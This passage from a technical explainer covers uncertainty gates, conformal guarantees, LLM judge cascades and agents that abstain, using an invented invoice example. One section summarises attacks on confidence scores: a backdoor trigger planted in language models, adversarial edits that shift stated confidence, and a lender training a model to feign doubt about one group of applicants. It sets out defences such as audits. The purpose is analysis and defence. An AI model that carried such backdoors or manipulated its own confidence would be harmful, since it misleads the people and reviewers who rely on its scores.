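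The method requires a loss that has a maximum and never increases when the gate becomes stricter. Generalized risk meets this condition because rejecting more outputs can only remove accepted errors. Selective risk can increase, because rejecting a correct output raises the error rate among the outputs still accepted. For losses that can increase this way, Angelopoulos and colleagues show that the true average loss can come arbitrarily close to the maximum, whatever the target. *Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses* (2026) extends the method to such losses if the procedure is stable, which roughly means that one more checked output barely changes the result.

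Badshah, Emami and Sajjad (2026), in *SCOPE*, use a related formula to limit the selective risk of language-model judges. They accept the most lenient threshold at which

number of accepted errors − α × number of accepted outputs ≤ −1

For the invoices and α = 2.5%, this gives 9 − 15 = −6 at a threshold of 0.95, which passes, and 20 − 20 = 0 at 0.90, which doesn't. Coverage is 60%, compared with 40% for Learn then Test.

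Badshah and colleagues present a theorem that this keeps the average error rate among accepted judgements at or below α, but the theorem can't hold in every case. Suppose α is 10% and a judge is wrong on 11% of comparisons, with a score that contains no information about which ones. Some samples will contain few enough errors for the judge to pass by chance. The gate accepts judgements only in those cases, and 11% of the judgements it accepts are wrong. Learn then Test allows for this case, because its guarantee is only that such a judge passes with a probability of at most δ.

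The formula worked in the experiments, where the scores were informative. The experiments used 1,000 comparisons to set the threshold and another 1,000 to test it, and repeated this with 1,000 random splits. With an error limit of 10%, the average error rate was between 9.7% and 9.9%. The gate accepted up to 2.4 times as many judgements as simpler methods under the same limit.

### What the guarantees cover

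Neither Learn then Test nor conformal risk control guarantees that a particular accepted output is correct. Learn then Test gives a high-probability bound on selective risk. With δ = 5%, at least 95% of possible calibration samples (the checked outputs used to set the threshold) lead to a gate that keeps this risk within the limit, but the company can't tell whether its own sample is one of them.

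Conformal risk control limits the expected error only on average. As *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) explains, the average is taken over both the calibration sample and the new output, so a gate calibrated on one particular sample can exceed the limit. When Angelopoulos and colleagues used the method to limit the share of polyp tissue that a model missed in gut images to 10%, the average over 1,000 random splits of the data was 9.87%, with a standard deviation of 1.14 percentage points. Many of the splits must therefore have exceeded 10%, although part of the variation came from the limited number of test images.

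Both methods assume that the checked outputs and the new ones come from the same source. Learn then Test requires independent draws from one distribution. Conformal risk control requires only exchangeability, which means that every ordering of the outputs is equally likely. A supplier's new invoice layout can break either assumption. *A uniform improvement to conformal risk control via a generalization of e-closure* (2026) states that the model must also stay the same. An update by the model's provider may therefore require a new sample of checked outputs.

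An average error rate over all invoices can also hide a much higher rate for one supplier. The guarantee for one gate doesn't extend to a chain of gates, because their risks can add up.

### After a rejection

When a gate rejects an output, the input still needs an answer. The gate with a threshold of 0.90 sends the clerk 200 invoices, 80 of them with wrong amounts. If the clerk corrects 90% of the wrong amounts, 8 errors remain, in addition to the 20 that the gate accepted. The company then has 28 wrong amounts in 1,000, or 2.8%. This is higher than both the generalized risk of 2% and the selective risk of 2.5%, neither of which counts errors that remain after review.

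Imperfect reviews also change Chow's calculation. A review that leaves a tenth of errors uncorrected costs 5 + 20p on average, so paying without a review is cheaper if p is below 5/180, or about 2.8%.

A stricter gate helps only if the clerk's reviews stay accurate. With a threshold of 0.98, the gate accepts 3 errors and sends the clerk 600 invoices, 97 of which have wrong amounts. If the clerk still corrects 90% of the wrong amounts, about 13 errors remain in total. But if the longer, duller list makes the clerk less attentive and the clerk corrects only 75%, about 27 remain, hardly fewer than with the lenient gate.

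Rejected cases may also be harder for people. Jung and colleagues collected three to five human opinions per chatbot comparison. On average, 90% of people chose the majority answer when the judge had accepted the case, but only 82% did when it had abstained. A clerk's accuracy on ordinary invoices could therefore be a poor guide to their accuracy on rejected ones.

If the gate rejects 200 invoices a day and the clerk can review only 150, the backlog grows by 50 a day. Reviewing the lowest scores first makes sense if all errors cost the same. If they don't, the clerk should review an invoice with a 5% chance of losing €2,000 before one with a 40% chance of losing €50, because the expected losses are €100 and €20. Even with a fixed number of reviews, the company then needs calibrated scores again, not just scores that rank invoices correctly by their chance of error.

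Lin and colleagues describe a more general approach called learning to defer, which also accounts for how well the person would do. The system hands a case to the person only if the model's expected loss exceeds the person's expected loss plus the cost of asking. If an invoice is too blurred for anyone to read, sending it to the clerk wastes time, however low its score, and the company would do better to ask the supplier for another copy.

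### Escalating to a stronger model

Escalating to a stronger model is often cheaper than escalating to a person. In a cascade, a cheap model handles every case first and passes those with low scores to a stronger one. In a hypothetical example where the cheap model costs 1 unit per case, the strong one costs 10, and 30% of cases are passed on, the average cost is 1 + 0.3 × 10 = 4 units per case. At these prices, the cascade costs less than using the strong model for every case as long as the cheap model passes on fewer than 90% of cases.

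Jung and colleagues built a cascade of judges from Mistral-7B, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4-turbo. If a judge's score was too low, the next judge took over, and if the last judge's score was also too low, the system abstained. They set all the thresholds by testing from strict to lenient, as in Learn then Test, with δ = 10%.

The score is the average of a judge's probabilities across up to five simulated people, each simulated by giving the judge a few examples of one person's preferences. On one set of chatbot answers, with GPT-4-turbo as the judge and five simulated people, the score had an AUROC of 0.72, compared with 0.64 for the plain token probability. Its calibration error was 0.10, compared with 0.22.

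The next table shows the results on Chatbot Arena, a collection of human votes on pairs of chatbot answers. The cost includes only payments to OpenAI, not the computation for Mistral-7B.

| Judge | Agreement with people | Coverage | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 on every pair | 77.8% | 100% | 1.00 |
| Cascade, target 80% | 80.2% | 77.6% | 0.22 |
| Cascade without GPT-4, target 80% | 80.3% | 68.3% | 0.13 |
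| Cascade, target 85%, one simulated person | 85.2% | 60.9% | 0.66 |
| Cascade, target 85%, five simulated people | 85.8% | 63.2% | 2.85 |

Each cascade met its target in 90% to 91% of the random splits, in line with the guarantee set by δ. On the summaries, the cascade met the 90% target in 90.8% of splits, while the obvious method met it less than half the time. Coverage was 55.7% with the cascade and 57.7% with the obvious method, so the guarantee reduced coverage by only 2 percentage points.

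Going from GPT-4 alone to the first cascade raised agreement by 2.4 percentage points and lowered coverage by 22.4 points, or about 9 points of coverage lost for each point of agreement gained. Part of that loss came from relying mostly on weaker judges, which cut the cost by nearly 80%. Raising the target from 80% to 85% added 5 points of agreement and lowered coverage by another 16.7 points, or about 3 points lost for each point gained. This is close to the rate for Alves and Vermeersch's classifier, which lost 2.7 points for each point gained.

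Simulating more people added only 2.3 points of coverage and made the cascade almost three times as expensive as a single GPT-4 pass. Badshah and colleagues use a cheaper score that needs two passes. They show the judge each pair of answers in both orders, because judges often favour an answer for its position. If the judge gives answer A a probability of 0.9 when it comes first and 0.3 when it comes second, the average is 0.6. The entropy of that average is 0.67 nats, close to the maximum of 0.69, so the gate would probably reject a judgement that looked safe when A came first.

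The models in Jung and colleagues' cascade are old, and newer ones would probably reach the same targets with higher coverage. Jung and colleagues measure agreement with people rather than correctness, and their method compares only two answers at a time. *Localize-Then-Decide Guarantees for LLM Judgments* (2026) extends such guarantees to larger sets of candidates.

Escalating an output to a stronger model can't restore information that an earlier step lost, such as strikethrough formatting, and a high score from the stronger model would make the error harder to notice.

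### Agents that stop, ask or reconsider

An agent has more options than a gate on a single output, because it can ask a question, change its plan or stop before an action it can't undo. Lin and colleagues argue that the risk of failure alone is therefore a poor basis for deciding when to intervene. Suppose two agents each have a 30% chance of failing to pay the right supplier. One hasn't yet chosen between two suppliers with the same name, and a short question would tell it which to pay. The other has already sent the money, so a question wouldn't help.

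Lin and colleagues recommend estimating how much an intervention would improve the expected result and intervening if the improvement exceeds the intervention's cost. Chow's rule is the special case in which the only alternative to answering is to abstain at a fixed cost.

One method for clarification requests chooses the question with the largest expected reduction in uncertainty about what the user wants. Suppose a user asks an agent to pay "the Miller invoice" and there are four equally likely candidates, two from March and two from April. The uncertainty is 2 bits. Asking for the month would remove 1 bit. Asking for the invoice number would remove both bits if the user knew it, but if the chance of that is 50%, it would also remove 1 bit on average. The agent should ask only if the expected gain is worth the interruption.

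An agent can also stop just part of a task. *AgentAbstain* (2026), a benchmark of whether agents know when not to act, counts a response as an abstention if the agent blocks the problematic step and completes the safe ones. A language model labels each response, and it agreed with the majority of three people on 196 of 200 responses. It labeled the other four as abstentions when the majority did not, so using a model to label responses may slightly overstate how cautious agents are.

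In *Agentic Uncertainty Quantification*, Zhang, Choubey and colleagues (2026) built an agent that reconsiders actions it is unsure about. At every step, it states its confidence and explains its doubts. If its confidence is below a threshold, usually between 0.8 and 1, it makes three new attempts that address those doubts. The program then scores each proposed action by adding up the confidence of the attempts that propose it and dividing by three. For example, if two attempts propose opening a drawer, with confidences of 0.7 and 0.8, and one proposes opening the fridge, with 0.9, the drawer scores 0.5 and the fridge 0.3. The higher score is still below the threshold, so the agent reads the full history of the task, instead of only the last few steps, and tries again.

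On ALFWorld, the simulation of household tasks, the agent's final confidence had a calibration error of 0.174, compared with 0.306 for a standard agent. A version that kept its earlier doubts in memory but never reconsidered an action had an error of 0.109, so reconsidering wasn't necessary for better calibration. Better calibration also doesn't show that the agent reconsiders at the right steps. In Lin and colleagues' ALFWorld tests, stated confidence did worse than the step number, so a threshold on stated confidence could easily miss the steps that most need a second look.

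## How changed inputs and attacks defeat a score

Engineers choose a gate's threshold using outputs they have already checked, so the threshold works only while new outputs resemble those. New outputs may differ when a supplier redesigns its invoices, a new group of customers arrives or a provider updates its model. Someone may also manipulate the score.

### More errors at the same coverage

In the invented invoice example, the gate with a threshold of 0.90 accepts 800 of 1,000 amounts, and 20 of those accepted are wrong. Suppose 100 of the invoices come from one supplier, which now prints last month's balance where the amount due used to be. The model often copies the balance, and the score stays high because the balance is clearly printed.

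| | Before the redesign | After the redesign |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted from this supplier | 80, of which 2 wrong | 78, of which 50 wrong |
| Accepted from all others | 720, of which 18 wrong | 720, of which 18 wrong |
| Coverage | 80% | 79.8% |
| Selective risk | 2.5% | 8.5% |
| Cost of wrong payments | €4,000 | €13,600 |

The number of wrong payments more than triples, but coverage falls by only 0.2 percentage points because it depends on the scores, which have hardly changed. Coverage typically varies by more than 1 point between batches of this size by chance alone, so someone who monitors only coverage would not notice the problem.

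Coverage can also drop while the model still reads the amounts correctly. For example, fainter scans may lower the scores without causing errors. A program that compares new scans with old ones could detect the redesign, but it couldn't show whether it causes errors. To find that out, somebody has to compare accepted amounts with the invoices.

### Changes in the model's settings

The scores can change even if the documents and the model stay the same, because they also depend on settings such as temperature, which sharpens or flattens the model's probabilities. Suppose a model assigns probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 to three possible amounts at a temperature of 1. At a temperature of 0.5, the probabilities become about 0.78, 0.20 and 0.02. The most likely amount is the same and is no more likely to be correct, but a gate with a threshold of 0.7 now accepts it.

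*Auditing Conformal Prediction for Language Models Under Inference-Time Model Shift* (Doula and Mühlhäuser, 2026) measured how much such changes affect the sets of answers that conformal prediction produces. The researchers tested eight small language models at four temperatures and three levels of quantization, which stores a model's numbers with fewer bits to save memory. The target was for 90% of the sets to contain the right answer.

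On MMLU-Pro, a benchmark of difficult multiple-choice questions, the models ran at a temperature of 0.5 with the strongest quantization. When calibration used the same settings, 90.2% of the answer sets contained the right answer. When calibration used one of the other eleven combinations of settings, the average was 63.9% and the lowest result was 50.8%.

The failures occurred mainly at low temperatures, probably because the model then puts nearly all the probability on its first choice, and a right answer ranked lower drops out of the set. But the same kind of mismatch did little harm with other models and questions, and sometimes the sets contained the right answer more often than intended. Because the effect varies, an engineer can't rely on a fixed safety margin to correct for it.

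### What conformal methods can restore

Ordinary conformal methods require checked and new outputs to come from the same source. Several methods relax this requirement, but each needs some information about how the source has changed.

Weighted methods can correct for a change in the mix of inputs. Suppose 900 of the 1,000 checked invoices are printed and 100 are handwritten. The gate accepts 750 of the printed ones, 12 with wrong amounts, and 50 of the handwritten ones, 8 with wrong amounts. New customers then raise the handwritten share of all invoices to half. A program can give each printed invoice in the sample a weight of 0.5/0.9, or about 0.56, and each handwritten one a weight of 0.5/0.1, or 5. The accepted invoices then have a total weight of about 667, of which the wrong ones make up about 47. Selective risk in the new mix is therefore about 7%, up from 2.5%, and the engineer can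 choose a stricter threshold without checking any new invoices.

To weight the checked invoices, the program needs an estimate of how common each kind of input is now compared with before, which it can get from unchecked invoices. The error rate and the scores for each kind must also have stayed the same. Weighting can't account for the redesigned invoices, because the old sample contains none of them. It also makes the sample less informative. Here, 100 of the 1,000 checked invoices carry half of the weight, so the sample is only as informative as about 360 equally weighted invoices.

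A related method handles changes in how common each correct answer is, such as when a document-sorting program starts to receive more credit notes. The method needs the new proportions, which it can estimate from unlabelled documents if the credit notes themselves look the same as before.

Adaptive conformal inference makes no assumption about how the data change, but it has to learn the right answer after every prediction. It then adjusts the error rate it aims for:

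aₜ₊₁ = aₜ + γ · (α − eₜ)

Here α is the target error rate, aₜ is the adjusted target at step t, and γ controls the size of the adjustment. The value of eₜ is 1 if the last set missed the right answer and 0 otherwise. Each miss lowers the adjusted target for the next step, and each success raises it slightly. Over a long period, the average error rate approaches α, but the rate can still be far too high for one supplier or during one week.

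Many gates can't provide this feedback. If a clerk checks only the rejected invoices, nobody learns which accepted amounts were wrong.

To handle changed settings, Doula and Mühlhäuser calculate a separate threshold for each combination of settings and use the most cautious one. The guarantee then holds whichever combination is running, but the sets are larger. An engineer also has to calibrate every combination in advance, which is impossible for a model version that the provider hasn't released yet. *Domain-Shift-Aware Conformal Prediction for Large Language Models* (2025) and *SHIFT-JEV* (2026) develop methods specifically for language models under shift.

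### Wrong outputs that look certain

An attacker who wants a wrong output to pass a gate needs to raise its score. Galil and El-Yaniv (2021) showed in *Disrupting Deep Uncertainty Estimation Without Harming Accuracy* that tiny changes to photos can raise an image classifier's scores for wrong predictions and lower its scores for correct ones without changing the predictions, so monitoring accuracy would not reveal the attack.

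ResNet50, a standard image classifier, got 76% of the photos right both before and after the attack, but its AURC rose from 0.070 to 0.457. A constant score would have an AURC of about 0.24 for the same predictions, so the manipulated score was much worse than having no score. The attack didn't require access to ResNet50's internals. It used ten other models of the same design as stand-ins. The shared design probably helped, because the same attack raised AURC only to between 0.30 and 0.36 for four other designs.

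Galil and El-Yaniv also attacked SelectiveNet, a classifier trained together with its own gate, this time with full access to the model. In one version, selective risk rose from 0.67% to 8.29% at the same coverage. Across all predictions, 6.46% were wrong, so accepting every prediction would have given a lower error rate than using the gate.

The attacker must know which predictions are wrong, or have another model that can tell. This requirement makes large attacks harder, but it protects invoices poorly because a dishonest supplier knows the correct amount. An attacker may also not care about correctness. Galil and El-Yaniv give the example of an attacker who makes a lender's model look certain about every approval in order to bankrupt the lender.

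These are old results for image classifiers. The language-model attacks discussed next lower the score instead, so they don't show how easily someone could make a language model's wrong answers look certain.

### Correct outputs that look doubtful

An attacker who lowers the scores of correct outputs can cause wrong payments indirectly, by overwhelming the reviewers. Suppose the attacker lowers the scores of 200 of the 780 correct amounts that the gate would have accepted, so the gate sends them to the clerk instead. The clerk now receives 400 invoices instead of 200, still with only 80 wrong amounts. If the clerk has time for only 200 and picks them at random, about 40 of the wrong amounts go unreviewed. The company may then lower the threshold to clear the backlog, which lets through more errors.

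Zeng, Jin and colleagues (2024), in *Uncertainty is Fragile*, planted a backdoor in four language models, so that they behaved normally unless the input contained a certain trigger. The trigger made the models spread their probability more evenly over the options of a multiple-choice question while keeping the same first choice. With the simplest trigger, the attack succeeded on 97.2% of questions for one model and 100% for the other three.

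Any increase in uncertainty counted as a success, so the figures don't measure how many answers would have fallen below a gate's threshold. The attacker also has to fine-tune the model before the company uses it, so the risk is greatest for models downloaded from an untrusted source.

Changing a model's stated confidence requires only access to its input. *On the Robustness of Verbal Confidence of LLMs in Adversarial Attacks* (Obadinma and Zhu, 2025) reports that altering questions with synonyms, typos and other small edits reduced average confidence by up to 30%. The typical effect was smaller. Across two models, three question sets and four ways of asking for confidence, the average drop was 5.8 percentage points for a synonym attack and 7.6 points for random word changes.

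GPT-3.5's confidence scores were easier to attack when the model stated its confidence at every step of its reasoning. On one set of questions, random word changes lowered its average confidence from 68.8% to 58.7% with this method, compared with a drop from 94.1% to 93.4% when it gave only an answer and a number.

Random word changes also altered an average of 42% of the answers that had been correct. Some of these edits removed words, which can change a question's meaning, so a changed answer isn't necessarily a mistake. For a pipeline, a changed answer may be a bigger problem than a lower score, especially if the new answer still passes the gate.

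### Uncertainty as a pretext

Sometimes the company running the model has a reason to manipulate the score. *Confidential Guardian* (Rabanser, Shamsabadi and colleagues, 2025) describes a lender that doesn't want to serve a certain group. It trains its model to be unsure about these applicants and sends them through a lengthy review instead of rejecting them. Many give up, and regulators see few rejections.

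Rabanser and colleagues trained models to give a chosen group low confidence scores while still predicting the correct result. In one test, the group was borrowers under 35 with low credit scores who wanted a home improvement loan, about 2% of the data. Accuracy was 91.7% before the manipulation and 91.8% after it, so an accuracy audit would have missed it. But the expected calibration error (ECE) rose from 0.009 to 0.029, because the model was right about these borrowers far more often than its scores implied.

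In another test, a classifier of everyday images became unsure about willow trees. Its accuracy stayed at about 84%, while its ECE rose from 0.066 to 0.182. Willows made up only 1% of the images, so changing their scores alone can raise the ECE by at most about 0.02. Most of the increase must have come from other images, perhaps as a side effect of the training. A more precise manipulation might barely change the overall ECE, so an auditor should measure calibration for each group separately.

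Rabanser and colleagues propose an audit that checks whether the calibration error in any range of scores exceeds a limit. The provider could cheat by showing the auditor different scores, so it must supply a zero-knowledge proof, a cryptographic proof that the scores came from the model it has committed to. The proof doesn't reveal the model. It took 0.42 seconds per record for the loan model but an estimated 333 seconds per image for a larger image classifier, which suggests it would be impractical for a large language model at present.

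The audit works only if the auditor's data include enough people from the target group. Detection became less reliable as the researchers removed members of that group from the data. A failed audit doesn't prove bad intent, because models can be poorly calibrated by accident.

### Fresh labels, random audits and independent checkers

Reviewers can discover scores that are too low during their normal work. If a clerk finds that 95% of the amounts with a score of 0.6 are correct, those scores are too low. Falsely high scores are harder to discover because the outputs are accepted without review.

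Recalibrating on fresh labels can correct the scores for the redesigned invoices if the labels include accepted amounts from that supplier. Of the 78 accepted amounts, 50 are wrong, so a separate curve for this supplier would lower their scores to about 0.36 and the gate would reject them. Reviewing them would cost €390 and could prevent €10,000 in wrong payments. A single curve for all suppliers would lower these scores less, because it would be fitted to 798 amounts, most of them correct.

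Recalibration is much weaker against a deliberate attack. If no invoice in the fresh sample contains a backdoor's trigger, the scores look normal. In a similar test, Zeng and colleagues trained one of their models further on 2,000 clean questions, and the attack still succeeded every time.

Random audits of accepted outputs don't use the score, so manipulating the score can't keep an output out of the audit. Suppose the company checks 100 randomly chosen accepted amounts and raises an alarm if six or more are wrong. At the original error rate of 2.5%, about 4% of such audits would raise a false alarm. At 8.5%, about 86% would raise an alarm. The audit costs €500, while the redesign causes €9,600 in additional losses per 1,000 invoices.

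A random audit is poor at finding a few carefully chosen errors. If a fraudster gets five wrong amounts past the gate, an audit of 100 out of 800 payments misses all five about half the time. The company can reduce the potential loss by always checking the largest payments and auditing the rest at random. It should choose the sample after the gate has decided, so that nobody can predict which payments will go unchecked.

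With an independent checker, an attacker has to deceive two systems, but the two may share weaknesses. In Galil and El-Yaniv's tests, attacks developed on one set of models also worked on others. When they attacked a group of five ResNet50 models using stand-ins of the same design, the AURC rose from 0.064 to 0.381. With stand-ins of different designs, it still rose to 0.291. A checker built on a different kind of model is therefore better, but it may not be enough. Checking the invoice amount against the original purchase order adds information that the sender doesn't control.

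There is little evidence on how these defences perform against an attacker who knows about them and adapts. Galil and El-Yaniv did give the attacker full access to groups of models that score images together. Larger groups resisted the attack better than smaller ones, but the AURC still rose about eightfold. Rabanser and colleagues found that weakening their manipulation made it harder to detect but also made it separate the target group less clearly. They didn't test a provider that designs its manipulation to pass the audit.

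Zeng and colleagues used the same attack against each defence without adapting it. Filtering suspicious words from the input left its success rate at 98%, and removing a fifth of the model's parameters lowered it to 76.8%. An attacker who had prepared for those defences could presumably do at least as well. Random audits rely on sampling theory, which holds however the attacker adapts, as long as the attacker can't influence which outputs the auditor selects or how the auditor labels them.

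## Carrying uncertainty through later steps

A gate decides what to do with an output before the next step receives it. The alternative is to pass the output on with its uncertainty and decide at a later step.

Suppose a program multiplies an estimated amount of 100 ± 5 by an estimated exchange rate of 1.10 ± 0.02, where the figure after each ± is a standard deviation. If the errors are independent, the result is 110 ± 5.9. A program that received only 100 and 1.10 would return 110, with no sign that the true value could easily be 105 or 115.

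### Where the 5.9 comes from

If the amount is too high by 5, the result is too high by 5 × 1.10 = 5.5. If the rate is too high by 0.02, the result is too high by 100 × 0.02 = 2. Independent errors partly cancel, so the combined error is the square root of the sum of their squares, √(5.5² + 2²), or about 5.9.

The same reasoning works for any smooth function f of uncertain inputs x₁ to xₙ. First-order error propagation replaces f with a straight-line approximation around the inputs' average values, which gives

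σ² ≈ Σ aᵢ²·σᵢ² + 2 Σ aᵢ·aⱼ·cov(xᵢ, xⱼ)

Here aᵢ is the slope of f with respect to input i, σᵢ is that input's standard deviation, and the second sum covers every pair of inputs. The covariances are zero if the errors are independent. The result would be 110 ± 7.5 if the amount and the rate were always too high or too low together, and 110 ± 3.5 if one were always too high when the other was too low. Correlation matters even more in long sums. The total of 100 amounts of ± 5 each has an error of ± 50 if the errors are independent, and ± 500 if one cause shifts all the amounts together.

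The approximation is very accurate for the product above, but it fails when f bends sharply or jumps within the plausible range of an input. Suppose a program checks whether an amount of 990 ± 20 exceeds an approval limit of 1,000. The answer is "no" at 990 and at nearby amounts, so the slope is zero and the formula gives an uncertainty of zero. But if the error is normally distributed, there is a 31% chance that the true amount exceeds the limit.

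Errors in reading invoices also rarely fit a range like ± 5. If a model reads an amount as $1,480, with a 90% chance of being right and a 10% chance that the correct amount is $1,840, the average is $1,516 with a standard deviation of $108, but neither possible amount is $1,516. A reliability score of 0.9 by itself is even less informative, because it doesn't show how far off the amount would be if it were wrong. A later calculation needs the possible values and their probabilities.

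### Sampling through the pipeline

The general method, Monte Carlo simulation, is to draw a value for each uncertain input, run the pipeline, store the result and repeat. The spread of the results is the uncertainty of the output. The method also works for approval limits, misread digits and programs whose inner workings nobody knows. For the amount of 990 ± 20, about 31% of the runs would require approval.

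In *Uncertainty Propagation in Data Processing Systems*, Manousakis, Goiri and colleagues (2018) use a known statistical bound to choose the number of runs, n. The probability that the simulated distribution is off by more than ε anywhere is at most 2e^(−2nε²). A 99% chance of being within 5 percentage points requires about 1,060 runs, and halving the permitted error quadruples that number. This takes almost no time when each run is a multiplication, but making a thousand language model calls for each invoice would be far too expensive for most companies.

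Manousakis and colleagues built both methods into MapReduce, a framework that spreads large calculations over many servers. Their system, UP-MapReduce, uses the first-order formula for smooth steps. If a step has a jump, the system samples only when the jump falls within the input's plausible range. It also samples when it has no information about the function.

The UP-MapReduce evaluation compared the system's error estimates with 10,000 runs of each complete application. The estimates were very close for six of eight applications, including regression and clustering. They were noticeably off for two matrix calculations when the inputs were very uncertain, and sampling didn't correct them. UP-MapReduce samples each step separately, which loses the correlation between errors in intermediate values that came from the same input. A simulation preserves this correlation if it carries each draw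 from the first step to the last.

When programmers supplied the formulas for the slopes, carrying the uncertainty made the applications only 6% slower on average. Without those formulas, the slowdown could be much greater.

In one application, UP-MapReduce estimated the average internet delay in the United States from measurements at 68 locations. Using a quarter of the measurements cut processing time by 62.5%, with an estimated error of 9%. With much smaller samples, the error rose to as much as 93%. A pipeline that passed on single numbers would have returned an estimate in both cases without indicating that only the first was usable.

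### Several candidates instead of one

When the possible values are words, a step can pass on a list of candidates with a score for each. The speech recogniser that wrote "Feet down" when the speaker said "Heat down" might, with invented numbers, score "Feet down" at 0.5, "Heat down" at 0.4 and "Sit down" at 0.1, based on the sound alone. The next step controls a heating system, where past commands suggest that "Heat down" makes up 1 in 50 commands and each of the others 1 in 10,000. Multiplying the two numbers for each candidate and rescaling the results to add up to 1 gives "Heat down" a probability of 99%. If the recogniser had passed on only its best guess, the next step would have had no other candidates to compare with "Feet down".

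This works only if the right candidate is on the list. The recogniser's scores also mustn't already reflect how common each phrase is, or the calculation will count that twice. If each of four steps produces five candidates for every one it receives, the list grows to 625, so a practical system discards unlikely candidates along the way and may lose the right one.

### Maps of doubtful regions in medical images

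In the examples so far, a person had to work out how a later step should use the uncertainty. A neural network can learn this from data instead.

Mehta, Christinck and colleagues tested this on pairs of networks that analyse brain scans (*Propagating Uncertainty Across Cascaded Medical Imaging Tasks for Improved Deep Learning Inference*, 2021). In one pair, the first network creates a missing type of MRI scan from three other types, and the second marks the tumour. They ran the first network 20 times with random parts switched off and measured how much each point of the created scan varied. They then gave the second network the average scan and a map of this variation.

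In one patient, the first network created a bright spot inside a ventricle, one of the brain's fluid-filled cavities. Without the map, the second network marked the spot as swollen tissue, which cannot occur there. The map showed that the spot was doubtful, and when the second network was trained with such maps, it did not make this mistake.

One of the other two pairs looked for multiple sclerosis lesions, and the other predicted scores on tests for Alzheimer's disease. Passing on the map improved the final result in all three cases, though it's not clear by how much. The results section gives a gain of 2% to 12% over passing on the average output alone, while the introduction gives 1% to 5%. The researchers didn't test whether the gain for lesions could be due to chance, because each training run took about four days.

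The maps also made training more demanding. A network's uncertainty estimates are too low for scans it was trained on, so the second network has to learn from maps of scans that the first was not trained on. For the lesions, Mehta and colleagues trained each network on only 40% of the data. Passing on the individual samples instead of a map gave results that were about as good but took longer to compute.

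A map can improve the final result without showing which network the remaining uncertainty comes from. Feiner, Menten and colleagues (2023), in *Propagation and Attribution of Uncertainty in Medical Imaging Pipelines*, raise this objection and sample through the pipeline instead. Their first network reconstructs an MRI scan from incomplete raw data and estimates the uncertainty of each pixel. They draw 256 versions of the scan, and the second network estimates the brain's volume from each one, along with the variance of its own estimate. Then

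total variance = variance of the 256 estimates + average of the 256 stated variances

The first part comes from the reconstruction and the second from the volume network. With an eighth of the raw data, the total standard deviation was about 70 millilitres, and the volume network's part alone was 66. (The parts add up as variances, not as standard deviations.) Even a perfect reconstruction would therefore have barely reduced the total, so improving the volume network was the better first step towards a more certain result.

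That conclusion depends on how the method draws its samples. It varies each pixel independently, whereas real reconstruction errors often affect neighbouring pixels together. Independent errors largely cancel out in a volume estimate, so the method may understate how much the reconstruction contributes to the total uncertainty. The total also seems too low. If errors were normally distributed with a standard deviation of 70 millilitres, the estimates would be off by about 56 millilitres on average, but they were off by 66. Feiner and colleagues acknowledge that calibration remains unsolved, and they didn't test whether their method made the volume estimates more accurate.

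### Intervals for the whole cascade

Conformal methods can provide a range that contains the true value at a chosen rate, but a range calibrated only for the last step may not achieve that rate for the whole pipeline. *Confidence Calibration for Systems with Cascaded Predictive Modules* (Gong, Yao and colleagues, 2023) studies a pipeline that receives two photos of rooms. The first model estimates how far away everything in each photo is, and the second uses these distances to predict how much the two views overlap. If the distances are wrong, even a perfect second model bases its prediction on the wrong room layout.

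The simplest solution is to calibrate on examples that include both the original photos and the true overlap. Such examples may not exist if separate teams develop the models. Gong and colleagues therefore work out the final error from two separate sets of data:

final error ≤ U + W

U is how much the prediction changes when the second model receives the first model's estimate instead of the correct distances. W is the second model's error when it receives the correct distances. Suppose U is at most 0.3 and W is at most 0.2, each in 95% of cases. Each limit fails at most 5% of the time, so both hold at least 90% of the time, and a range of ±0.5 around the prediction contains the true value at least that often. This is true no matter how U and W are correlated. The method tries different ways of dividing the permitted 10% failure rate between the two limits and uses the one that gives the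 narrowest range.

This range is often wider than necessary. A second version groups similar examples and calculates a range for each group. The table shows the results for a target of 90%.

| Calibration | Ranges that contained the true overlap | Average width |
|---|---|---|
| Second model only, weighted conformal method | 27.5% | 0.33 |
| Second model only, adaptive conformal method | 19.6% | 0.30 |
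| Whole pipeline, complete examples | 90.9% | 1.14 |
| Separate data for each model | 99.6% | 1.50 |
| Separate data, grouped | 90.8% | 1.22 |

The first two methods are designed for changed inputs, yet their ranges missed the true value most of the time. They adjust for unfamiliar distances but still measure the second model's error as if those distances were correct.

The grouped version gave a range 1.22 wide, close to the 1.14 from calibration on complete examples. But the overlap is a proportion between 0 and 1, so a range that wide rules out very little. Most of the width comes from the pipeline's predictions, which weren't accurate enough to support a useful range at 90%. Groups can also be too small. Gong and colleagues aimed for ten examples per group, and with too many groups the ranges contained the true value less than 90% of the time.

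### Confident about the wrong input

Language-model agents have the same weakness as the second model in that pipeline. A score for a step's output usually reflects how well the output follows from the input, so a wrong output can score well if it follows from a wrong input. In a made-up example, a step is right 95% of the time when its input is right and 10% of the time when its input is wrong. If 70% of its inputs are right, its output is right 0.7 × 0.95 + 0.3 × 0.10 = 69.5% of the time, but a score that covers only the step itself will be close to 0.95.

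Duan, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2025), in *UProp*, divide an agent's uncertainty at step t into two parts:

H(yₜ | x) = H(yₜ | y₁, …, yₜ₋₁, x) + I(yₜ ; y₁, …, yₜ₋₁ | x)

Here x is the task, yₜ is the decision at step t, and H is entropy. The first term is the uncertainty that remains once the earlier decisions are known. The second term, the inherited uncertainty, is mutual information, which measures how much the decision depends on what the agent did earlier.

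Suppose an agent picks one of two folders with equal probability, then opens the only file in it. Once the agent has picked a folder, its uncertainty at the second step, about which file to open, is 0. But across many runs it opens each file half the time, which is an uncertainty of 1 bit, all of it from the choice of folder.

Calculating the inherited part exactly would require exploring every path the agent could take. UProp instead samples ten complete runs, with ten possible decisions at each step, one of which the run follows. It estimates what a step inherits from an earlier one as

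−ln Σ exp(−N·dₙ²/2) + constant

where N is the number of sampled decisions and dₙ is the difference in wording between the n-th of these and the one the agent followed. The more the alternatives differ from the chosen decision, the more uncertainty UProp passes on.

This estimate doesn't include the current decision. UProp measures how varied the earlier choices were and assumes that the variety affects what comes next. If an agent could find the same file with two very different commands, UProp would pass on uncertainty that has no effect on the result. If the agent chose the wrong folder every time, its choices wouldn't vary, so UProp would pass on no uncertainty despite the error.

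Duan and colleagues tested UProp with five models against seven scores designed for single answers, which they averaged over the steps of each run. On Linux operating system tasks, UProp's average AUROC was 0.771, compared with 0.748 for plain entropy, the best of the seven. On StrategyQA, whose questions require several searches, it was 0.628 compared with 0.593. UProp was not the best method for every model.

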